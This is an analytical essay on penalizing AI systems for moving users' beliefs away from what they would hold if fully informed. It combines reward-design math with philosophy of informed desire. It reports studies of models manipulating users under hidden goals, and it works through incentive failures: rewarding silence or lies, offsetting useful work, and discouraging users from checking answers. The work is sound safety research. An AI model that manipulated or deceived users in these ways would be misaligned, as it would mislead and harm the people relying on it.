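# Penalizing AI Systems for Moving Users Away from the Beliefs They Would Hold if Fully Informed

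## Penalties on influence and the baseline they measure from

An influence penalty is a term that a developer subtracts from an AI system's reward based on how the system changes people's beliefs or preferences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversation. The model was able to change participants' beliefs and subsequent behavior on questions of public policy, finance and health.

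An assistant that never changed a belief would be of little use, though, because people ask questions to learn the answers. A penalty therefore needs a reference point, the baseline, and the choice of baseline determines whether the penalty discourages manipulation, teaching or both. One candidate is the informed baseline, meaning the beliefs the user would hold, or endorse, if fully informed. The penalty would then apply only when the system moves the user away from those beliefs. The idea draws on the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would endorse after seeing the relevant information and having time to think.

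### Reward, credence and distance

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a number for them, the reward, and training adjusts the system toward actions that bring more of it. A designer who cares about something the reward leaves out can subtract a charge for it. The general form comes from research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. In the scheme of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at every step

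task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The weight β sets how large the penalty is for a given distance. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the benefit of a slightly shorter path. The agent still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

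An influence penalty puts the user's beliefs in place of the state of the room. A credence is how strongly a person believes a proposition, written as a probability from 0 to 1. If p is the user's credence after the system has spoken and q is the baseline credence, the system receives

task reward − β × D(p, q)

where D is some measure of distance. The simplest is the absolute difference, |p − q|, which puts credences of 0.9 and 0.1 at a distance of 0.8. Another, which Tarsney suggests for comparing beliefs, is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

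D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the two credences agree, and it gives more weight to changes near certainty. A move from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.020 against the old credence, while an equal move from 0.89 to 0.99 scores 0.081. The measure is also asymmetric, so a credence of 0.5 scores 0.51 against a baseline of 0.9, but a credence of 0.9 scores 0.37 against a baseline of 0.5. If the baseline is exactly 0 or 1 and the user is less than certain, the result is infinite, so a designer who wants certainty as the baseline has to swap the two terms.

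This arithmetic also works for things other than beliefs. *IncentRL* (2026) uses the same subtraction but measures the divergence between the outcomes an action leads to and those a designer prefers.

### What a penalty on all change costs

Suppose a user is 0.9 sure that two medicines are safe to take together, when they are not. She asks an assistant, and an accurate answer would lower her credence to 0.1. If the penalty is the absolute difference from her starting belief, then before weighting by β it is 0.8 for the accurate answer and 0 for silence. If a helpful answer gets a task reward of 1 and silence gets 0, silence scores higher whenever β is above 1.25. A false reassurance that moves her from 0.9 to 0.95 gets a penalty of only 0.05, a sixteenth of the penalty for the accurate answer. The gap is wider with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives 1.76 for the accurate answer and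 0.017 for the reassurance.

Lowering β does not fix this. The penalty depends only on how far the user's beliefs move, so a β small enough to allow the warning also allows a lie that moves them equally far.

Penalties on other behavior have a related problem. *RLVP* (2026), on training agents with penalties for checkable rule violations, describes an "inaction trap" in which task success fell to zero in every training run that had a penalty but no reward for the outcome. It recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and penalizing only what an agent does, never what it omits. The advice about outcome reward also applies to beliefs, but the advice about omissions applies less well, because in the medicines case the assistant's silence leaves the user in danger.

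Researchers who study AI influence often record its size but not its direction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, and others had one that served the user. The main outcome was the absolute size of the shift, so a 20-point shift counted the same in either case. This measure is reasonable for studying how far people move, but as a training signal it would penalize both kinds of chatbot equally for shifts of the same size. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues that evaluations should record the direction of a change as well as its size.

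A developer could instead look at how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues separate rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can scrutinize, from manipulation, which gets around her capacity to reason. The warning about the medicines is clearly legitimate by this standard. A penalty based on the distinction would require a reliable way to detect manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as a question for the field. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's minds. Even with reliable detection, a penalty on tactics would therefore apply to different conversations than a penalty on effects, which needs a baseline.

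### The candidate baselines

The user's starting beliefs are the easiest baseline to obtain, since a developer can ask for them before the conversation begins. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that people change without being manipulated, and often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Penalizing departures from this baseline can also encourage interference. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. An agent penalized for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, though it could have reached its own goal just as quickly without doing so. Similarly, an assistant penalized for changes in the user's beliefs could steer the user away from the leaflet in a medicine box,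 because reading it would change those beliefs.

Measuring from what the user would believe if the system did nothing removes that incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence along these lines, as causing a person's wants and evaluations to develop differently than they would under a policy of inaction. If the leaflet would have changed the user's mind anyway, the change incurs no penalty. But if there is no leaflet, she stays at 0.9 when the assistant does nothing, and the accurate answer still incurs a penalty of 0.8.

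The do-nothing baseline can lead an agent to undo its own useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their simulations, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be broken, because it would have broken had the agent done nothing. An assistant under the same scheme could warn the user, collect the reward for a helpful answer, and then talk her back up to 0.9. A variant compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, so it penalizes each change only once. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) lists as an advantage of this variant that not acting never incurs a penalty. That property is sensible for a robot near a vase but poor for an assistant, which would incur no penalty for staying silent when it ought to speak up.

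In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare users' preferences with their "natural" development, which they first described as that of an "omniscient" user who could access and take in all content. Nobody can collect data from such users, so they instead used a recommender that shows items at random. In simulation, penalizing shifts away from both this baseline and users' initial preferences lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, but the same content's score under users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. These results suggest that the penalties can keep simulated users closer to where they began. The experiment does not test whether a random feed brings users closer to what an omniscient user would want.

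In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cap how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences relative to a baseline policy that can vary with the setting. The baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings, while in education it might be what a human tutor would have done.

Using the truth as the baseline seems to fix the medicines case. The claim that the two medicines are safe together is false, so the baseline is 0. Silence leaves the user 0.9 away from it, while the accurate answer leaves her 0.1 away. Alongside their cap, Kanwal and Tran use a weaker standard of this kind, which requires that error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences not be expected to grow. They apply the rule only to factual error and advise caution where there is little evidence. Their rule would forbid the false reassurance but permit silence, which leaves the error unchanged.

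Tarsney rejects truth and justified belief as standards because they invite paternalism. A system meant to lead people to correct beliefs may have reason to mislead them, for instance by hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. Someone must also decide which beliefs are correct, and Tarsney thinks that in contested cases this would mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

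The informed baseline still favors moving beliefs in a particular direction, but that direction is set by what the user herself would believe if fully informed. The baseline needs careful definition, but the medicines case shows its appeal. If the user had read what pharmacists know about the combination, she would presumably no longer think it safe, so the accurate answer moves her toward the baseline and the reassurance moves her away.

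### Removing the incentive instead

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world's state "delicate" when it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and they decline to say which beliefs are good. They aim for a system that has no incentive to control delicate state, which is different from a system that tries to hold that state constant.

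The method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions to parts of the world and from those parts to the reward. The system has an incentive to control something when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the chain that runs through the delicate state. The designer chooses a default action, estimates how the delicate state would develop under it, and computes the reward for every other action as if the delicate state had developed that way.

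In a toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer computes the reward for pushing as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person has fallen into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the method to deception in small games. In a war game, cutting the link from the agent's decision to the other player's decision removed the agent's incentive to mislead, and it learned the honest policy.

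In the medicines case, suppose the reward is the user's rating of the conversation and the default action is silence. The designer then computes the rating as though her credence had stayed at 0.9. The assistant cannot raise its score by changing her beliefs, and it incurs no penalty for telling her the truth, but it also gains nothing from correcting her. Correcting her could even lower its score, since a user who still thought the medicines safe might well rate the warning as a mistake. A task reward that credits accuracy directly would restore the assistant's reason to answer, but someone would then have to judge accuracy.

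The approach avoids ranking beliefs, but it still needs a default course as its baseline. Farquhar and colleagues offer several ways to estimate it: simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state usually evolves, or freeze the state where it started. Beyond a single time step, designers cannot identify the effects the method needs from experiments alone, so they must rely on simulation or further assumptions. The default also limits what the system can do for people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that evaluating a system by the preferences people would have had without it gives up on helping them improve on those preferences, and can still produce harmful influence. In one of their examples, an assistant serves Derek's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by pushing him into a poet's life, which he turns out to hate.

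A system with no incentive to change people's beliefs may still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender whose users were assumed to grow more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but they did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. The researchers could not judge whether the remaining drift was good or bad, because they did not know what desirable behavior toward users' preferences would be. An informed baseline is meant to provide that standard for beliefs.

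## Theories that define a person's good by what she would want if fully informed

The idea of comparing people with their better-informed selves comes from ethics, where philosophers have used it to explain what makes something good for a person. On the simplest account, a person's good is whatever she wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) traces this account to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that people call the objects of their desires good. On a full-information theory, her good is instead what she would want if she had all the relevant information and reasoned without error.

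### Why actual wants mislead

In an example that goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, a person wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds gin, but it holds petrol. Getting what she wants would hurt her. The case is easy because she is wrong only about the means. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information about the glass would not change her desire for gin.

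In other cases information would change the desire itself. One of Sobel's examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would have an unhappy marriage. Another is a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

According to Sobel, a desire formed in ignorance can go wrong because it is for the option as the person imagines it, which may differ from the actual option. He compares full information to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clear her palate between flavors and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. They can do this without any view about which flavor she ought to prefer. In the same way, full information is supposed to show a person her options accurately and leave the preference to her.

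Heathwood doesn't think that desires need this correction. His example is a man who craves cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating the pie could be good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because the reaction would frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desire to go on a hike. We can therefore explain why he shouldn't eat the pie without appealing to what he would want if he were informed. Heathwood nonetheless calls the appeal to informed desires the orthodox view today.

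### Sidgwick, Brandt and Harsanyi

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick noted that people often want what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. They foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so the desire stays strong. Sidgwick therefore defined the desirable as what a person would desire if she thought she could attain it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. He included the first condition because sensible people stop longing for things they cannot bring about, such as fine weather, without thinking them any less good.

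Something desirable in this sense can still be a bad choice because of its side effects, so Sidgwick needed a further definition for a person's good on the whole. He considered defining it as what a man would seek if he could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of seeking it. He found this insufficient because some conduct changes what people want, and a man might live "the life of a contented pig" without ever regretting it, when he could have been something better. Sidgwick's final version says that a man's future good is what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him. The man therefore judges by the desires he has before his conduct changes them. The same precaution makes sense for an AI system that could make its users content with whatever it had done to them.

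Sidgwick noted that this definition relies only on actual or hypothetical facts, not on value judgments. He called it intelligible and admissible but preferred to say that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. Later philosophers took up the first definition. According to Heathwood, it inspired John Rawls, who in 1971 defined a person's good by the life plan she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

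In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt replaced the perfect forecast with a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading because Brandt took from actual therapies only the parts that confront a person with facts and logic. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, relying only on available information. Brandt ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards or punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could bring in values from elsewhere. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it, and irrational if it could not survive it.

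Brandt's standard is less demanding than Sidgwick's, and closer to the one Tarsney uses to define deception, because it is restricted to available information. Oddly, it also counts as rational the desires that people learn so firmly in early life that no information will shift them. Brandt accepted this result, but Sennett considers it a serious mistake, because a compulsive eater's desire would then be rational even if she fully understood the danger.

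The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, and he considers actual preferences that conflict with these mistaken. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and prefers medicine B, but his informed preference is for medicine A, because A is the best treatment and B would do little against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi's 1982 definition of rational wants, which crazy88 and a co-author quote in an essay on the forum LessWrong, requires all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

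For Harsanyi, a person's own informed preferences determine what is good for him. If a drug addict decides on careful reflection to quit, then quitting is his informed preference even if he lacks the willpower, and the same would be true of continuing if he carefully decided to do that. But Harsanyi excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands or a taste that someone pretends to have because it is fashionable. Brandt would count the compulsion as rational if it persisted after the person had considered all the facts. Harsanyi also acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, because they are what a person would want under conditions that may never occur.

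### From what she would want to what she would advise

A person's fully informed self has different needs from her actual self. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the showtimes, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. Heathwood cites a similar example from the philosopher James Griffin, who might want caviar if he fully appreciated it but would get nothing out of it now because his palate is untrained.

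Peter Railton dealt with this in "Moral Realism" (1986). He imagines an actual person, A, who becomes A+ by gaining unlimited powers of thought and imagination, perfect skill in choosing means to his ends, and full information about his own body, mind, circumstances and history, including the laws that govern them. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

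In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if Lonnie stayed dehydrated. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would have this wish. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have it.

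Philosophers call a fully informed self in this role an ideal advisor. The earlier versions come closer to using an ideal exemplar, a fully informed self whose own choices are the model to copy. The same two readings apply to beliefs. One problem with using an advisor is that she might despise her ignorant actual self and wish her ill. Heathwood notes that requiring her to promote the actual person's well-being would make the definition circular. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the advisor needs a standard for adapting her own wants to her actual self's circumstances, and that Railton does not supply one.

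Railton thought that people could improve their wants without ideal information. In his example, Lonnie feels unwell while traveling, happens to see a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles and feels better the next day. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels unwell in this way, perhaps without knowing why. Railton expected that, other things being equal, such learning would make people better judges of their own interests than outsiders are. But he also thought the process was unreliable, because a person can go through life without discovering some of her most basic interests.

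### The shared argument

The theories differ in their conditions but rest on much the same argument:

1. What is good for a person must connect with what she can care about.
2. Ignorance and error distort what she cares about.
3. Removing the ignorance and error removes the distortion.

Her good is therefore what she would want, or would want her actual self to want, once the ignorance and error are gone.

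Railton defended the first premise by saying that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of a person's good to include something that could not engage her in any way. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. Fanciullo reports in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers see some truth in Railton's remark but disagree about what it requires. Cases like the petrol and the milk support the second premise. The third is the most demanding, because it assumes that a person can take in all this information without changing in other ways that matter.

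Most of the well-known objections attack the third premise. Sobel, in earlier work, and Connie Rosati both doubted that anyone could fully grasp all the lives open to her. If no one could, nothing could remove the ignorance. David Velleman questioned whether the same facts would affect a person's desires in the same way however she pictured them. Rosati also used the first premise against the theory. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argued that a person may not care about what her informed self cares about, so the correction can break the connection that the first premise requires.

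David Enoch disputes the second premise. He argues that if a person's wants determine what is good for her, they can't be mistaken about it, so there is no reason to correct them. Sobel offers the ice-cream test in reply. Other critics, such as Richard Kraut, reject the conclusion, denying that anything is good for a person simply because she would want it if properly informed.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories based on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgment about their options. Ideal preferences are those people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and he calls theories based on them untenable.

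Fumagalli answers the objection that economists who correct people's choices have to imagine a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. He uses a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which treats one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices vary with how the options are presented, the method does not rank them, unless she demonstrably misunderstood them. He also answers the objection that nobody can work out people's informed preferences. He argues that researchers can combine several kinds of evidence, for instance by asking factual questions to check that people understood a choice, and can often settle on a range of answers where they cannot find a single one.

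Fumagalli concedes that this may not work when a person's choices are inconsistent throughout. He also accepts that how much information people need may vary with the person and the choice, and that reconstructing their preferences typically depends on value judgments about what welfare is. His defense therefore gives some support to a baseline of what users would think after carefully examining the relevant facts, but none to a baseline that requires complete information.

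### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a similar standard, "coherent extrapolated volition", for choosing an AI system's goals. He described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we hope to be, and had matured together. It concerns humanity as a whole and relies on the points where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky planned for a first AI system to work out this volition once and use the result to decide what kind of superintelligent system to create.

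A comment on crazy88's essay describes the basic procedure. The AI system observes a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. It then separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. If she is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, an accurate model of her decisions predicts that she will drink it. The corrected model combines her desire for water with the system's knowledge that the glass contains bleach, so the system brings her water. The commenter cautions that a model good enough to predict real people would be messy, and that getting coherent advice from it would be difficult.

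According to crazy88 and the co-author, Railton and Yudkowsky differ mainly in their aims. Railton was defining what is good for a person, so his account has to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky was proposing a way for an AI system to find out what is good for people, and such a method can be useful even if it is only roughly right. An informed baseline is also a practical tool, so an objection that defeats full-information theory as a definition of a person's good may not rule out the baseline, as long as the baseline is accurate enough for its purpose.

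### Wants and beliefs

These theories concern wants, while the penalty concerns beliefs, many of which are true or false regardless of what anyone would think. Railton used an example about belief to explain his view. Suppose a person who knew all the relevant physics would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The laws of physics, rather than her judgment, make the probability one fifth, and they also explain why she would judge it so. Similarly, the claim that the two medicines are safe together is false because of what they do in the body, and a fully informed user would reject it for that reason.

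The first premise of the shared argument does not apply to beliefs of this kind, because a fact about medicines does not have to engage the person who learns it. For them, asking what a fully informed user would believe is a way of finding the truth. Other beliefs, such as those about whether a tax is fair or a career is worth the sacrifice, may depend on what a person cares about, and these are more like wants.

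Surviving exposure to the facts also means something different for a belief than for a desire. On Brandt's account, a desire is rational if it withstands all the relevant information. Sennett objects that rational belief seems to require, in addition, that a person respond to the facts as she should. A user might distrust pharmacists so deeply that she would still falsely believe the medicines were safe after reading all their evidence. A baseline that applied Brandt's test to beliefs would treat this as her informed belief, and an assistant would incur a penalty for correcting her. Yudkowsky's approach avoids this problem by replacing the person's beliefs with the AI system's own. If a developer built the baseline in the same way, the assistant would incur a penalty for moving users away from whatever the assistant itself believed.

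## What "the beliefs a fully informed user would hold" could mean

For a yes-or-no question, the informed baseline is a number, q. It is either the credence the user would have in "yes" if she were fully informed, or the credence her fully informed self would endorse for her as she is now. To get a number from either definition, someone must specify what counts as full information. On the most literal reading, full information includes the answer to the question, so the baseline is the truth.

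### When the information includes the answer

The answer to a question is a piece of information, so a user with all the information would know it. Her credence in the true answer would be 1, whoever she is and however well she reasons. With certainty as the baseline, Kullback–Leibler divergence needs its two terms swapped, and it then reduces to

D(1 ‖ p) = −ln p

where p is the actual user's credence in the true answer. This is the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts. It is 0 for someone who is certain of the truth and grows without limit as her credence in the truth approaches 0.

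In the medicines case, the true answer is that the two are unsafe together. The user starts with a credence of 0.1 in that answer, which scores 2.30. An accurate reply that raises her credence to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.11, while a false reassurance that lowers her credence to 0.05 raises the score to 3.00. These results are sensible, but the only fact about the user they depend on is her current credence. A developer who knows the truth can train an assistant for accuracy directly, without referring to the user's informed self. The developer then also faces Tarsney's objection that a truth standard invites paternalism.

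The literal reading also makes scores depend on luck. Suppose a patient thinks an operation has a 0.5 chance of success, and an assistant correctly tells her that the evidence supports 0.9. If the operation is going to fail, a fully informed user would know that, so believing the assistant moves the patient away from the baseline and raises her score from 0.69 to 2.30. Over many patients the luck evens out. When nine operations in ten succeed, patients who believe 0.9 score 0.325 on average, compared with 0.693 for those who believe 0.5 and 0.470 for those who believe 0.99. The score therefore works as a training signal, but it doesn't depend on what the patient would think.

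The baseline becomes a separate idea if the informed user has seen the evidence but not the answer. The patient's baseline is then about 0.9 whether or not the operation will succeed. It can also vary between patients, because two people can draw different conclusions from the same trial results. For many factual questions, the distinction between seeing the evidence and knowing the answer makes little practical difference. A leaflet that warns against combining two medicines is only evidence, but most people who read it would be nearly certain.

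The baseline is also distinct from the truth on questions of value. A woman deciding whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home could know everything about the home, his health and her finances, and still have to weigh his wishes against her own. Someone who believes in moral facts might reply that full information would include them, so the informed user would again know the answer. Limiting the information to evidence that people can inspect avoids that dispute.

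### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney limits the information in this way. He wanted a standard to cover statements that mislead without being false. A politician who says that some people may have to pay more tax, knowing that everyone will, has said nothing untrue. A news channel can suggest that a group is unusually criminal by reporting every crime its members commit. Tarsney also wanted the standard to rely on the judgment of the person addressed, and he wanted anyone to be able to apply it without settling whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions.

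He says that a person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question if someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it and given her enough time to think, considering how hard the question is. These conditions are less demanding than the ones philosophers usually imagine in at least four ways:

- The person has only publicly available information.
- She has seen the records but may not have drawn the right conclusions from them, so she may not know what they show.
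- She may reason badly.
- Her time and other resources are limited.

A statement of any length is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose her credence is 0.5 and she would endorse 0.7 in those conditions. If we measure distance by absolute difference, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move her credence below 0.5 or above 0.9. If we use Kullback–Leibler divergence, with her credence as the first argument, the upper limit falls to about 0.88. An exaggeration that moves her credence to 0.85 isn't deceptive by either measure.

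Tarsney's definition of manipulation is parallel but concerns choices. Distance between choices is harder to measure, so he ranks them instead. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person choose an option that she would regard, under semi-ideal conditions, as worse for her in her actual circumstances than the one she would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened. This combines two of the earlier baselines, since it compares her choice with the one she would have made under the do-nothing course and ranks them by the judgment of her informed self.

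A statement can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a patient thinks a treatment has no serious side effects, but one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction. A vivid account of one such reaction might move her belief toward the baseline by correcting her estimate of the risk. It might also move her choice away from the baseline by frightening her out of a treatment she would choose on reflection.

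Before a developer could use the baseline, it should be expanded to include private information that the user is entitled to see. Tarsney defines available information as what is available to humanity as a whole, such as anything on the public internet. On a strict reading, this excludes the user's own medical record, which may show that a combination of medicines that is safe for most people is dangerous for her. An assistant that read the record and warned her would be moving her away from the baseline.

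### Truth, evidence and the user's own verdict

Tarsney's standard differs both from truth and from what it would be rational to believe on the evidence. The patient discussed earlier thinks her operation has an even chance of success, while the evidence supports a probability of 0.9. In this version of the case, the operation is going to fail, and she is a pessimist who, after reading all the evidence and thinking it over, would settle on 0.6 and consider that reasonable. An assistant tells her the probability is 0.9, and she believes it.

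| Standard | Baseline | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rational belief on the evidence | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| What she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The assistant's answer is acceptable only under the second standard. Under Tarsney's definition it counts as deceptive, which seems wrong because the assistant reported exactly what the evidence supports. This happens because the definition allows the informed person to reason badly. Tarsney accepts this because he wants to avoid controversial judgments about what it is rational to believe. The case may be rare, since the evidence she reads would include her surgeons' own estimate of 0.9.

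Earlier definitions of deception mostly rely on falsehood, intention or both. Tarsney reports three of them. Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. Park and colleagues (2023) define it as systematically causing false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than seeking the truth. Kenton and colleagues (2021) adapt a definition from research on animal communication, in which deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate only if something false were true. Each definition requires a third party to judge what is false.

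The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also starts from animal signaling and defines deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system. Such a definition wouldn't cover the news channel's reports if they left viewers with a belief that was true but poorly supported. Tarsney's definition would cover them if viewers would drop the belief after seeing representative figures. But his definition covers only statements, so an assistant that stays silent about the medicines doesn't deceive anyone by his standard. Kenton and colleagues, in contrast, say that withholding a signal can be a means of deception.

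Carroll and colleagues' 2023 definition of manipulation applies to a system that acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Tarsney objects that a system may affect people consistently even though its behavior as a whole doesn't look like the pursuit of any goal. He also thinks secrecy is unnecessary, because people can recognize an advertisement as manipulative and still fall for it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) supports the first objection, arguing that accounts of manipulation as intentional trickery suit cases where people use AI to deceive others, but fit poorly when an AI system manipulates without anyone intending it.

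Kenton and colleagues include in their account of manipulation influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation. Tarsney replies that a very trustworthy adviser might bypass deliberation too, because people believe what she tells them. He judges influence by its results, so well-founded trust isn't a problem.

An earlier proposal by Evans and colleagues (2021) comes close to an informed baseline. They suggest that users ask an AI system whether they would significantly change their minds about a topic after researching it independently for a day. If the system avoids falsehoods that it should have recognized, its answer would reveal that an earlier statement was true but misleading. Tarsney likes the idea but points out that people can't question an advertisement, and that a capable system might discourage them from asking or find another misleading answer. His definition includes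 a similar question in the standard, so it doesn't depend on the user to ask.

### Copying the informed self

The simplest baseline treats the informed user as an ideal exemplar and uses her credence. This works for claims about the medicines but fails for claims about the user herself. For example, the informed user is nearly certain of the claim "I have seen all the evidence about these medicines," and she is right. The actual user has read nothing, but suppose her credence in the claim is 0.4. If an assistant points out that she hasn't read the leaflet, her credence might fall to 0.05, which is further from the baseline. The penalty would apply to this correction but not to a false assurance that she had done her research.

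The belief "I need no second opinion" works the same way. The fully informed user already knows whatever a second doctor could tell her, so she can safely hold this belief, but the actual user can't. Training on this baseline would encourage an assistant to talk people out of checking what it told them.

The philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when someone defines a thing by what would be true under certain conditions, but creating those conditions would change the thing itself. Here, informing the user changes the answer to the question "Is she informed?"

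Tarsney used an exemplar in an earlier version of his paper but gave it up because, as with the film showtimes, a person may need to gather information that her informed self already has.

A developer could keep the exemplar and fix what each question refers to. The informed self would then consider whether *the woman who asked* has seen all the evidence, and would answer no. But many questions refer to the person asking without using the word "I". For example, whether a contract is hard to understand depends on who is reading it, and a fully informed reader would find it easier than the user does.

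### Asking the informed self for advice

An ideal advisor avoids this difficulty because she considers what her actual self should believe. She knows that her actual self hasn't read the leaflet, so she wouldn't want her actual self to believe otherwise. Tarsney's current definition takes this approach, using "endorse" to mean "endorse as rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances", judged from semi-ideal conditions. He expects that the beliefs a user would endorse are usually the ones she would form herself in those conditions. But both parts of the quoted phrase allow results that a developer wouldn't want.

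The word "rational" causes a problem because a false belief can be a reasonable response to misleading evidence. Suppose the user thought the medicines were safe because her doctor had mistakenly told her so. Her informed self might agree that a credence of 0.9 was rational for someone in that position. The baseline would then be 0.9, and an accurate warning would move her away from it. The problem is worse if her circumstances include what the assistant has just told her. It is usually rational to believe a reliable source, so the informed self could endorse a false belief that a normally reliable assistant had produced by lying.

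The words "otherwise appropriate" allow the baseline to include useful falsehoods. A patient awaiting an operation might do better if she were calm, and she might be calmer if she thought success almost certain. Her informed self would know that the evidence supports a 0.9 probability of success but might want her actual self to believe 0.99. If 0.99 were the baseline, an assistant would be penalized for correcting her estimate from 0.97 to 0.9 but might not be penalized for telling her there was nothing to worry about. Similarly, a smoker might want to overestimate the danger of cigarettes, and some people set their clocks five minutes fast to avoid being late.

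Even if the person would approve of these results and be grateful for the illusion, the assistant may still have wronged her. A belief affects more than the purpose it was meant to serve. The overconfident patient might put off making a will or arranging help at home, and her informed self would have had to foresee every such decision when she recommended 0.99. The assistant would also be acting on a prediction that she would approve, which she never had the chance to confirm. By contrast, a person who sets her own clock fast has made the choice herself and can allow for the five minutes.

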